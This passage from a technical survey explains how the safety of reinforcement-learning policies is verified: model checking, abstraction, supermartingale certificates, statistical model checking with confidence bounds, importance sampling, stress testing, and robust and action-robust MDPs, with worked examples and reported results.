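Gross also measured accuracy, the share of states in which the network picks an optimal action. Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks had an accuracy of only 39% but still completed both jobs with probability 1. The reverse happened in one of six runs with the fuel requirement:

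| Stage of the run | Accuracy | Probability of meeting the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network as first written | 37.9% | 1 |
| After correcting states with wrong actions | 98.4% | 0 |
| After one round of model-checking feedback | not stated | 1 |

The correction fixed most of the wrong actions but made the policy fail. Accuracy weights every state equally, however often the taxi visits it. The model for this requirement has 6,880 states, so an error rate of 1.6% leaves at most about 110 wrong states, and a single one on the taxi's route can be enough to make every run fail. The original network chose many wrong actions, but in states where they did no harm.

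A policy can have high accuracy and still fail on every run, even if only the states it visits are counted. For example, a policy that makes 100 decisions per run and gets only the last one fatally wrong is right 99% of the time. A policy can even have 100% accuracy and never reach the goal, because an action counts as optimal if the best result is still possible afterwards. This happens in Frozen Lake with the policy that heads up throughout the top row and follows the best policy elsewhere.

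Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a policy is safe. It can still help locate errors, which is how Gross used it, but a separate calculation is needed to establish whether those errors matter.

A verified probability also covers only the property in the formula. The six two-job taxi networks all passed a check that ended with the second job. When Gross gave them a third job, four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Two of the six also failed the fuel requirement with probability 1, although they always completed the first two jobs.

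The tasks were small, with at most 16,496 states and networks of at most two layers of 32 neurons. Frozen Lake and the other tasks are public, so the language models may have seen them or related policies in training. The language models' most common mistake, in about 40% of answers, was writing a weight matrix with the wrong number of rows. The program caught these errors before model checking began.

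### Grouping states and assuming the worst

When there are too many states to list, an abstraction can group them, as in the worst-case proofs of the previous section. Unlike in those proofs, random slips keep their probabilities. The abstraction doesn't specify which state in a group the system is in, so the analysis assumes that an adversary chooses the state that makes harm most likely. This produces an MDP in which the adversary chooses the actions, and the maximum probability of harm in this MDP is an upper bound on the real probability.

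Suppose a robot walks along ten cells in a row, one cell per step. The fifth cell is icy, and the robot falls with probability 0.05 when it leaves that cell, so its true probability of falling is 0.05. If all ten cells form one group, the adversary can place the robot on the ice at every step. The bound is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40, for ten steps, and 1 for an unlimited horizon. The bound drops to 0.05 if the abstraction uses three groups: the cells before the ice, the icy cell and the cells after it. The robot can then cross the ice only once, because the adversary can no longer move it back to the ice afterward.

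Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to neural policies with action noise. Their fault model covers commands that fail and "sticky" commands that the machine carries out twice. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible starting states into boxes, each with a range for every variable.
2. Split each box until the network picks the same action throughout each piece.
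3. For each piece and each possible fault, calculate a box that contains all the next states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the horizon, then find the adversary's highest probability of reaching a failure.

If the bound for a starting box is too high, the program splits that box and repeats the calculation. Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole, with commands sticking 20% of the time. They proved large regions of starting states safe, but only for seven steps. The pendulum model grew to about 225,000 abstract states, and the calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart.

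Policies that choose actions at random need an extension, because the probabilities of their actions also vary within a box. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) replaces each probability with an interval. If a network picks "left" with probability 0.6 in one corner of a box and 0.8 in another, the adversary may use any value from 0.6 to 0.8. The highest probability of failure is again a valid upper bound for a fixed number of steps.

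### When many paths add up to harm

Vinzent and colleagues removed the fixed horizon in their 2026 extension of predicate abstraction. In the worst-case version, a counterexample is one path to an unsafe state, but the probabilistic version usually needs several. If the permitted probability of harm is 0.1, a counterexample is a set of paths to unsafe states with a total probability above 0.1, together with an adversary and a starting state.

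Such a counterexample can be spurious for four reasons:

- The machine cannot follow one of the paths, whatever the policy does.
- The network would choose a different action somewhere along one of the paths.
- Each path is possible, but the paths need different starting states, so their probabilities do not add up.
- The paths could share a starting state under other policies, but not under the network's choices.

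The worst-case version already handled problems with individual paths, but the need for a common starting state is specific to probabilistic counterexamples. Suppose two harmful paths each have probability 0.06, one starting in cell 3 and the other in cell 7. If both cells are in the same group, the abstraction adds the probabilities and gets 0.12, which exceeds the limit of 0.1, even though no actual starting cell gives more than 0.06. The program removes this counterexample by adding a predicate that separates the cells, such as x ≤ 3.

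The program can check whether the probability of harm stays below a given threshold, or it can search for that probability. In a search, the abstraction gives an upper bound, and paths the network can actually follow give a lower bound. The program stops once the bounds differ by at most a chosen amount, which was 0.05 in the main experiment.

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and policy. They used networks of the same sizes as before and versions of their earlier benchmarks in which chance can cause harm. A block may fall onto a table that has room for only a few blocks, a tile may slide into a forbidden position, or a truck carrying more than one package may drop one. The program completed 16 of the 32 analyses within limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

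| Task | Completed | Examples of bounds on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking four blocks | 5 of 9 | 0.17–0.19, 0.25–0.27, 0.37–0.41 |
| Stacking six or eight blocks | 9 of 11 | 0.27–0.30, 0.95–1 |
| Sliding tiles | 2 of 8 | 0.95–1, 0.1–1 |
| Delivering packages | 0 of 4 | 0.1–1 |

The bound of 0.17 to 0.19 is for a policy with 64 neurons per layer and took about two hours to compute. A worst-case check would classify this policy as unsafe because harm is possible. The program can also run that check if the permitted probability is set to 0. The policy failed at a threshold of 0 and passed at 0.2, and each check took just under two hours. For this policy, computing the bound gave more information than either check and took almost no extra time.

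An interval from 0.1 to 1 means that harm has a probability of at least 0.1 from some starting state and could be almost certain. Ten of the twelve tile and package analyses ended this way. Five of the 16 incomplete analyses overall narrowed the interval to less than 0.3 wide.

In ten of the 16 completed analyses, harm had a probability of at least 0.95. The lowest upper bound in the experiment was 0.19, so the program has not yet confirmed a probability of harm as small as a safety-critical machine would need. Proving that harm is unlikely may be harder than proving that it is likely, because the abstraction would have to exclude nearly all harmful paths rather than find a few likely ones.

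Keeping the probabilities added little to the time needed to build the abstraction. Analysing the counterexamples often took the most computation. In eight cases, the program collected sets of more than 10,000 paths, and six of those analyses ran out of time or memory. Policies that choose only among the currently available actions were especially difficult to analyse, and nine of 13 analyses did not finish.

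Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers. Only Storm solved any of the 32 problems. It solved one in 180 seconds, and the new program solved the same problem in less than 80. The model checkers were not built for neural networks, and the translation made them represent the network's calculations as part of the model. These findings are consistent with Gross's results, which relied on running the network separately and on models small enough to list.

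### Certificates

A certificate bounds the probability of harm without listing states or following paths. It is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state, with high numbers for unsafe states. On average, V never increases from one step to the next, so its values over time form a supermartingale.

The bound follows from a short argument. Let λ be the lowest value of V in any unsafe state, and let h be the probability that V ever reaches λ. Stop each run when that happens. The average of V at that point cannot exceed its value at the start, V(s₀). Runs that reached λ contribute at least λ · h to the average, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore λ · h ≤ V(s₀), and

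P(harm) ≤ h ≤ V(s₀)/λ.

Suppose a robot is d cells from a drop on an endless walkway. Its policy always heads away from the drop. Each command moves it one cell away with probability 0.6, but misfires with probability 0.4 and moves it one cell closer. Try V(d) = 0.8^d. The average value after one step is

0.6 · 0.8^(d+1) + 0.4 · 0.8^(d−1) = 0.98 · 0.8^d,

which is lower than before. At the drop, V = 1. From ten cells away, the probability of ever falling is therefore at most 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The proof covers infinitely many states and an unlimited horizon in one line.

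This bound is valid but loose. With V(d) = (2/3)^d, the average stays the same at each step, and the bound becomes (2/3)^10, or about 0.017, which is the true probability. The reachability equations require the value in a state to equal the average value after the next step, while a certificate only requires it to be at least that average. Any non-negative function that meets this condition and is at least 1 in every unsafe state is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) instead uses a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely within a fixed number of steps.

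Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extended certificates to cover reaching a goal as well as avoiding harm. To prove a reach-avoid probability of at least p, they require four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, and while V is at most 1/(1 − p), its average falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step.

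By the inequality above, V reaches the unsafe level with probability at most 1 − p. Because V is non-negative, it cannot keep falling by the fixed amount ε forever, so with probability 1 the run ends either at the goal or at the unsafe level. On the walkway, if the goal is 20 cells from the drop, the function 0.8^d, scaled to equal 1 at the start, gives a lower bound of 0.893 on the probability that the robot reaches the goal without falling. The true probability is 0.983.

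Engineers have long used Lyapunov functions, which decrease on every step, to prove that systems without noise are stable. A supermartingale needs to decrease only on average, so noise can make it increase on some steps. But this method cannot prove that harm has probability 0, because it uses the value 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of avoiding harm, and that value is infinite when p = 1.

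For complicated systems, a computer has to find the certificate V. One program trains a neural network as a candidate, and another looks for states where the conditions fail. Those states become new training examples, and the cycle repeats until the check succeeds. The guarantee depends only on the final check, not on how the candidate was found. If the search fails, the policy may still be safe.

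The conditions are hard to check because they must hold at infinitely many points. A program tests one point in each cell of a grid and adds a margin for how much V and the system's behaviour could vary within the cell. The faster V can change, the finer the grid has to be.

Requiring a higher probability of safety, p, makes this worse. If a starting state is one unit of distance from an unsafe one and p is 99.9999%, V has to climb from 1 to a million over that distance. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) trains the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to climb from 0 to about 13.8. This makes the decrease condition somewhat stricter, but the gentler slope more than compensates. Combined with tighter estimates of how fast the networks can change, this approach verified probabilities as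 high as 99.9999%. It assumes bounded noise with a known distribution.

That figure is far stronger than any of Vinzent and colleagues' results, but the two are not directly comparable. Badings and colleagues' procedure can adjust the policy while it searches for a certificate, whereas Vinzent and colleagues analysed finished policies, most of which were bad. Certificates of this kind also need continuous states and actions, while the block and tile tasks have integer states and discrete actions.

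Recent work has widened the range of certificates. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers systems that change continuously in time and gets a bound of the same form, 1 − 1/β. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), Abate, Contro and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning could supply some certificates, because with a suitable reward, subtracting a policy's expected future reward from a constant gives a certificate. They confirmed this on small grids, but it applies only to requirements that the policy meets with probability 1, and an approximate value function from training would still need checking.

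A loose certificate can also tolerate errors in the assumed noise. On the walkway, 0.8^d remains valid for any misfire probability up to about 0.444, while (2/3)^d fails above 0.4. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, include such unknown quantities in the certificate, so that one proof covers a range of values. They tested the method on random walks with continuous states.

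## What can be concluded from simulated runs alone?

Many simulators let an engineer start a run, supply actions and see what happens, but do not provide the transition probabilities required for model checking. Statistical model checking, which the Racetrack study used, works with such a simulator. An engineer fixes the policy, simulates k independent runs and counts those with the property of interest, such as a crash. If c runs crash, the estimated crash probability is c/k, and a statistical formula gives an interval around it. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true probability in at least 95% of repetitions.

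### How many runs?

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, derive the number of runs from an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959. The probability that the estimate is too high by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²), and the same limit applies to estimates that are too low. An error of at least ε in either direction therefore has probability at most 2e^(−2kε²). For this to be at most δ, we need

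k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Setting ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, gives 18,445 runs. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many.

The formula does not include the number of states. The simulator needs to store only the current state, so memory use stays constant as the model grows. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) calls this the distinguishing advantage of the approach. A bigger model takes more time only if its runs take longer to simulate.

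Okamoto's bound requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of crashes, needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision, and Budde and colleagues recommend it instead. Robotics benchmarks often use far fewer runs than either method requires. *RoboLab* (2026) runs each policy ten times per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the policy succeeds half the time. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points either way.

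### Intervals that are too narrow

The textbook confidence interval assumes normally distributed errors and is too narrow for some failure probabilities. The problem is most obvious when no run fails. The sample then has no spread, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0, even after only ten runs.

Stopping rules cause a similar problem. Many tools recalculate the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. A lucky streak at the start makes the interval narrow and ends the test early, so even Clopper–Pearson intervals lose their guarantee when a tool uses them this way. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that let the user specify the error in advance, and only two used a method with a valid guarantee by default.

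Average costs are harder to estimate than probabilities. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a mishap that costs 1,000, and all other runs cost nothing, so the average cost is 1. There is a 61% chance that 500 runs include no mishap, in which case the textbook confidence interval is 0 to 0. In an experiment with these numbers, Budde and colleagues found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. A valid interval requires a known limit on the cost of a run.

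Verifying safety over an unlimited horizon by simulation also requires extra knowledge of the system. The patrol robot from the value iteration example eventually crashes with probability 0.5, but a simulation that ends each run after 1,000 patrols would show a crash in about one run in 2,000. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) assumes a known lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. This limit makes it possible to conclude, with a stated confidence, that a run will never leave a set of states once it has circulated among them for long enough. The method often takes minutes, while an earlier one could need simulations longer than the age of the universe for a chain with 12 states. But it has to keep counts for the states it visits, so its memory use is no longer constant.

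### Rare harm

Suppose each run has probability p of ending in harm. The chance that N independent runs are all harmless is (1 − p)^N. When an engineer has seen N harmless runs and no harmful ones, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

N ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Showing that harm has probability at most 1% takes about 300 harmless runs, and one in a million takes about 3 million. Estimating the probability to within one in a million with Okamoto's bound would take 1.8 trillion. (Mileage arguments for self-driving cars use the same calculation, as described under "What has each criterion shown in aviation, driving and medicine?")

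A single failure raises the number of runs required from about 3/p to 4.7/p. The engineer cannot simply add runs after a failure, because that is another stopping rule. Suppose the plan is to accept the policy after 3 million harmless runs, or after 4.74 million if exactly one of the first 3 million fails and none of the rest do. A policy whose true probability of harm is one in a million then passes 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%.

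*CORE-RL* applies the exact version of this bound to policies that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work. In one test without noise, a simulated four-legged robot stayed within its safety limit in all 10,000 runs, which gave an upper bound of about 0.0004 on the probability of exceeding it. This is higher than 3/10,000 because the bounds for all nine noise settings must hold at once with 90% confidence. The runs must be independent, so the simulator draws a new starting state and new noise for each one.

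Each of these certificates applies to one noise level. A policy for driving a simulated robot to a goal failed in 3% of runs at the highest level of action noise, and in 68% when the same level of noise also affected its observations.

Direct simulation finds failures slowly, even when a machine is only moderately reliable. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.036% for Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, engineers can expect about one failure in 2,800 runs and need about 280,000 runs to collect 100.

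### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes harm more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. The simulator draws random events x from a distribution q instead of their real distribution p. Each harmful run then counts as p(x)/q(x), and every other run counts as 0. The average of these values over all runs estimates the real probability of harm.

Suppose a vehicle crashes only if three brake commands all fail, each independently with probability 0.01. The probability of a crash is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the simulator raises the failure probability of each command to 0.5, one run in eight crashes, and each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. With 125 crashes in 1,000 runs, the estimate is

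125 × 0.000008 / 1,000 = 0.000001.

The typical error of this estimate is about 8%. Direct simulation would need roughly 140 million runs to be as precise.

The method can fail badly if q doesn't raise the probability of every kind of failure. Suppose a sensor fault also causes a crash, with probability two in a million, and the engineer doesn't know about it and so leaves its probability unchanged. The true probability of a crash is then about three in a million, but 1,000 runs will almost certainly include no sensor faults. The estimate stays near one in a million, and the engineer can't tell from the sample that it is wrong. If the fault occurred in a run where all three brake commands worked, that run would have a weight of (0.99/0.5)³, or 7.8, and would raise the estimate to almost 0.8%, more than 2,000 times the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which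 estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls this problem under-coverage.

A good choice of q therefore depends on knowing how the policy fails. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds q from a mixture of simpler distributions for simulations with many random inputs. Even with a good q, the usual error estimates for weighted averages are only approximate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs.

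### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a second learning program to choose the disturbances, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. Its rewards have three parts:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
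- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without failure, it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is the most probable. In the braking example, three failed commands total 3 ln(0.01) = −13.8, while the sensor fault has ln(0.000002) = −13.1. If the search found the sensor fault, it would rank it above the three failed commands.

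Taking probability into account matters because failure is almost always possible. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for us to avoid it. A search for any failure at all might return only such cases. The method can also work without access to the simulator's internal state, by choosing the seeds of its random number generator. (Its results for aircraft appear under "What has each criterion shown in aviation, driving and medicine?")

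A search for the most likely failure returns a single path, and the probability of that path can be far below the total probability of failure. Suppose a policy can fail along 1,000 paths with probability one in a million each, and along one other path with probability two in a million. A perfect search returns the two-in-a-million path, but the total probability of failure is about 0.001, which is about 500 times the probability of that path.

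*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) treats three tasks separately: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Importance sampling can estimate the probability, and stress testing can help by showing where to sample. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) built the sampling distribution from a trained stress-testing policy. They tested it on a simple runway problem where a formula gives the exact probability of failure, 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, or about one failure in 2.5 trillion direct simulation runs. Ten million samples gave a rough estimate of the right order of magnitude, 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

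### Why runs cannot prove a worst-case claim

One harmful run refutes the claim that a policy is surely safe, as long as the model allows every event in the run. It doesn't matter how the engineer found the run or how improbable it is, so stress testing is well suited to refuting such claims.

No finite number of harmless runs proves the claim, because harm may be too rare to have shown up yet, as in the 1,000 walks along the ledge. More such runs lower the upper bound on the probability of harm, but never to 0.

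Simulated runs can provide stronger evidence about the worst case if we know a lower bound on the probability of each possible outcome. Suppose every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.1 and a run lasts five steps. Any harmful path from the starting state then has a probability of at least 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so after about 300,000 harmless runs we can conclude with 95% confidence that no such path exists. This is not a proof, and reaching the same confidence for 50-step runs would take about 3 × 10⁵⁰ of them.

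A finite run cannot refute the claim that a robot will eventually reach its goal, because a robot that is still on its way when the simulation ends could still arrive later.

Simulation is also weak when the worst case depends on choices that have no assigned probabilities, such as an opponent's moves. According to D'Argenio and colleagues, many tools silently pick among such choices uniformly at random, so the simulated opponent acts randomly instead of trying to cause the most harm. Simulating many different opponents is better, but the most damaging one may not be among them. The highest probability of harm found this way is therefore evidence that the worst case is at least that bad, but the true worst case could be higher.

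### Averages that hide a bad region

A simulator usually draws the starting state at random, so the result is an average over starting states. Suppose there are 100 equally likely starting regions, and the policy fails 50% of the time in one and 0.1% of the time in each of the others. The overall probability of failure is about 0.6%, which would meet a limit of 1%.

An engineer who simulates 10,000 runs and records only the total sees about 60 failures. Simulating 100 runs in each region and counting the failures separately would show about 50 in the bad region and at most a few in any other. The Racetrack maps used this method, with one estimate per cell. This method can still miss a bad spot within a region.

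Guarantees that hold for every region at once require more runs. If each of 100 independent intervals has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is over 99%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of being wrong among the intervals. With δ = 0.05/100 and a margin of error of 0.05, the formula requires about 1,660 runs per region instead of 738, which brings the total to about 166,000.

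An adaptive test can choose its runs more selectively. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a model to predict the probability of failure from each starting state, uses the predictions to choose the next state to test, and updates the model with the results. The predictions can direct testing to weak regions, but they do not replace an interval based on runs from those regions.

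### A tool for ordinary benchmarks

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that applies statistical model checking to any environment with Gymnasium's standard interface. It estimates average total reward, run length, the probability of reaching the goal, and other user-defined properties of complete runs. The user can either fix the number of runs or the computing time and accept the resulting confidence interval, or specify an error and let the tool run until the estimate meets it. The default is a relative error of 5% at 95% confidence.

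The tool includes methods with valid guarantees, but it uses the textbook methods by default. Gros and colleagues chose these because they are standard practice and need fewer runs. In their experiments, Clopper–Pearson intervals took about twice as many. The default is risky when harm is rare, because a first batch without failures gives an interval of zero width, and the tool can then stop sampling.

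They tested trained policies in eight environments: a grid with moving obstacles, a car in a valley, a simplified driving game, the Atari game Breakout and four simulated robots. The grid policy's average reward was low, at 0.14 with later rewards discounted, because it reached the goal in only 49% of runs and runs were long. Its estimated collision probability was 0.0, so it must often have stood still until time ran out. In the driving game, the policy reached the goal in 84% of runs and crashed in 8%.

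A valid guaranteed interval can be very wide, as it was for Breakout. Over 10,000 games, the average discounted score was 1.55, but the interval ran from 1.52 to 13.28. A game can score up to 864 points, and a sample of 10,000 games is too small to rule out that about 1.4% of games reach that score, which would add almost 12 points to the average.

Valid methods also need correct limits on the total reward. Gros and colleagues state that total reward in the driving game ranges from −100 to 150, but they report an average of 209, and the rewards they describe can total as much as 250. If the tool used the stated range, its guarantee for that average does not hold.

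### Certificates from sampled runs

The certificates in the previous section required known dynamics, but recent work instead fits a certificate to simulated runs. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, label each complete run as safe or unsafe. A neural network compresses the camera image of each state into a short list of numbers z, and the certificate is a linear function B(z) that classifies the state as safe if B(z) ≥ 0. They fit two such functions, one for a cautious safe region and one for a more generous region around it.

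The guarantee accounts for the fact that a more flexible function is easier to fit to the sampled runs. Let k be the number of runs that violate the fitted conditions, let d be the number of adjustable parameters, and let m = k + d − 1. With N runs and confidence 1 − δ, the stated bound on the probability of a violation is

ε ≥ (m + √(2m ln(1/δ))) / N.

Each extra parameter therefore counts like one more violation. The formula gives too low a bound when m is small. For m = 0 it gives 0, whereas N runs without a failure justify only a bound of about 3/N at 95% confidence. For m = 1 it gives about 3.4/N instead of 4.7/N.

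The method assumes that all starting states are safe and that a stricter limit on violations gives a smaller safe region. The sampled runs must also come from the policy and noise that the guarantee is meant to cover. After fitting the certificates, Prashant and Easwaran train the policy further on states between the two regions. This changes the policy, so it needs new certificates.

| Environment | Violation probability before further training | After |
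|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 0.11–0.41 | 0.09–0.18 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.21–0.48 | 0.10–0.15 |

The further training made the bounds much tighter, but they still allow a violation in up to 18% of the robot's runs. Badings and colleagues' certificates, which relied on known dynamics, gave far stronger guarantees, although on different tasks.

For a physical machine, all these results also depend on how closely the simulator matches reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real runs with many simulated ones, with the aim of giving a valid interval for the policy's real performance.

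## What if the noise level itself is unknown?

An average-case figure is only as good as the probabilities behind it. Suppose the ledge from the first example is either dry, with a slip probability q of 0.05, or wet, with a slip probability of 0.2. The engineer doesn't know which, and considers both equally likely. A robot that always steps arrives with probability (1 − q)^5, and there are three ways to summarize its chances:

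| Method | Calculation | Probability of arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over models | 0.8^5 | 0.328 |
| Average over models | (0.95^5 + 0.8^5)/2 | 0.551 |
| Average slip rate of 0.125 | 0.875^5 | 0.513 |

The last two figures differ because the ledge stays wet or dry for the whole walk, like the earlier floor that was dry on some days and wet on others. Each successful step is evidence that the ledge is dry, so later steps are safer than the first. A robot that has completed four steps succeeds on the fifth with probability 0.900, not 0.875. The function (1 − q)^5 is convex in q, so its average is never below its value at the average q.

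The average over models also depends on the weights. If the engineer assigned probability 0.9 to the ledge being wet, the average would be 0.372 instead of 0.551. The worst case over models requires no weights, only a list of models that includes the true one.

### Robust and interval MDPs

A robust MDP replaces the exact transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. An interval MDP is a simple kind of robust MDP that gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability, such as 0.05 and 0.2 for a slip. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define an optimal robust policy as one with the highest expected return under the worst probabilities in the set. If the return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the robust Bellman equation is

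V(s) = max over actions a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′),

where U(s, a) contains the permitted distributions of the next state. The minimum is the only difference from the ordinary equation. Researchers call the imagined adversary who makes this choice "nature". Nature picks the probabilities, and chance then picks the next state.

With intervals, we can easily find the minimum by giving every outcome its lower limit and then adding the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first. In cell (1,2) of the 4×4 Frozen Lake map, the best policy heads left. The robot ends up in a hole, in a cell worth 13/17, or in a cell worth 14/17, each with probability 1/3, for an average value of 0.529. If each probability may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4, the worst case is 0.4 for the hole and 0.3 for each of the other two cells, which lowers the average to 0.476. The values of the other cells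 fall too, so a program has to repeat the calculation until all the values settle.

For the whole map, the results from the start are:

| Range for each of the three moves | Highest guaranteed probability of arriving |
|---|---|
| exactly 1/3 | 0.824 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.674 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.189 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 |

The first row is the pure average case, and the last is the pure worst case because its ranges allow any outcome to have probability 1. A robust MDP lies between the two because it averages over slips but assumes the worst case for their probabilities. The same policy is optimal in the first three rows, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the ranges widen.

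Sure and almost-sure verdicts, which depend only on the possible outcomes, don't change as long as every lower limit is above 0.

### When nature may choose afresh in each state

The robust Bellman equation requires a rectangular uncertainty set, which means nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for any other. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* adds independence over time, so nature may also choose differently at each step.

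On the small lake, the worst-case slip probabilities differ between cells. At (2,1), where the robot heads down, they favour slips to its left, towards (2,2). At (2,2), they favour slips to its right, towards (1,2). At (1,2), they favour no slip, which sends the robot straight into a hole. If the three probabilities must be the same in every cell, the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.787 under the same policy. Rectangularity therefore accounts for about three quarters of the drop from 0.824 to 0.674.

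A rectangular set that contains every model in the original set can only lower the guaranteed value, so the guarantee stays valid but may be too pessimistic. Researchers accept this because it makes computation easier. Abate and colleagues note that finding an optimal robust policy is NP-hard for general sets, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them. A compromise called s-rectangularity keeps the states independent but allows links between the actions in one state. The best policy may then have to choose actions at random.

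*Scalable Robust MCTS* shows that a fixed policy's total reward can be bounded without rectangularity. Its planner explores only part of the tree of possible futures and bounds how much reward the rest could add. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the explored futures cover at least 95% of the probability at each of the next ten steps under every permitted model. The unexplored futures can then add at most 0.5 to the total reward. Computing the bound still requires searching the linked set for the worst model, which may be hard.

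### Adversarial actions

In an action-robust MDP, the uncertainty is about which action the machine carries out. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) introduced two versions. In the first, an adversary's action replaces the policy's action with probability α. In the second, the machine always carries out a weighted mix, (1 − α)a + αb, of the policy's action a and the adversary's action b. The paper compares the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight.

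They prove that the first version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. For runs of fixed length, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give its Bellman equation. If Q(s, a) is the value of carrying out action a in state s, then

V(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of Q(s, a) + α · min over b of Q(s, b).

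The resulting guarantee covers any replacement of the chosen action with probability at most α, whatever the machine does instead, but it is more cautious as a result. Suppose a robot makes five moves beside a cliff, only one of its four actions leads over the edge, and a misfire replaces 10% of its actions. The robot falls with probability 12% if the replacement is uniformly random and 41% if an adversary chooses it.

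In the second version, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose a car must swerve left or right around an obstacle straight ahead, and the wheels follow the average of the policy's and the adversary's commands. If the policy always steers fully left, the adversary steers fully right and the car goes straight. If the policy picks a side at random and the adversary must commit without seeing the choice, the car swerves by half the full amount on average.

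Tessler and colleagues trained one neural network as the policy and another as the adversary, and tested them on simulated robots. On most tasks, both versions did better than ordinary training, even without disturbances. They highlight one exception, balancing a pole on a cart, where the first version did worse, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task. Their convergence proof covers the first version with exact calculations, but not with neural networks.

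In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), Nie, Fu and colleagues avoid training a separate adversary. The assumed adversary may change each component of every action by at most ε. Their method learns the usual estimate of future reward and a second estimate that assumes the most damaging change at each future step, and it trains the policy on a weighted combination of the two. They compared it with standard training and with their own runs of Tessler and colleagues' methods. Each cell below shows the average score without disturbances, followed by the score under the strongest of their attacks.

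| Simulated robot | Standard training | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The older methods did far worse here than in the 2019 tests. This may be partly because Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on a single task, while Nie and colleagues tuned theirs for each one. The new method had the highest average in every row, but its lead over the older methods on Walker2d under attack was small compared with the variation between runs. The strongest attack also cut its score by more than half on every robot.

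A better attack might lower these scores further, so they aren't a proven worst case. This attack follows a learned estimate and searches only approximately for the most damaging change.

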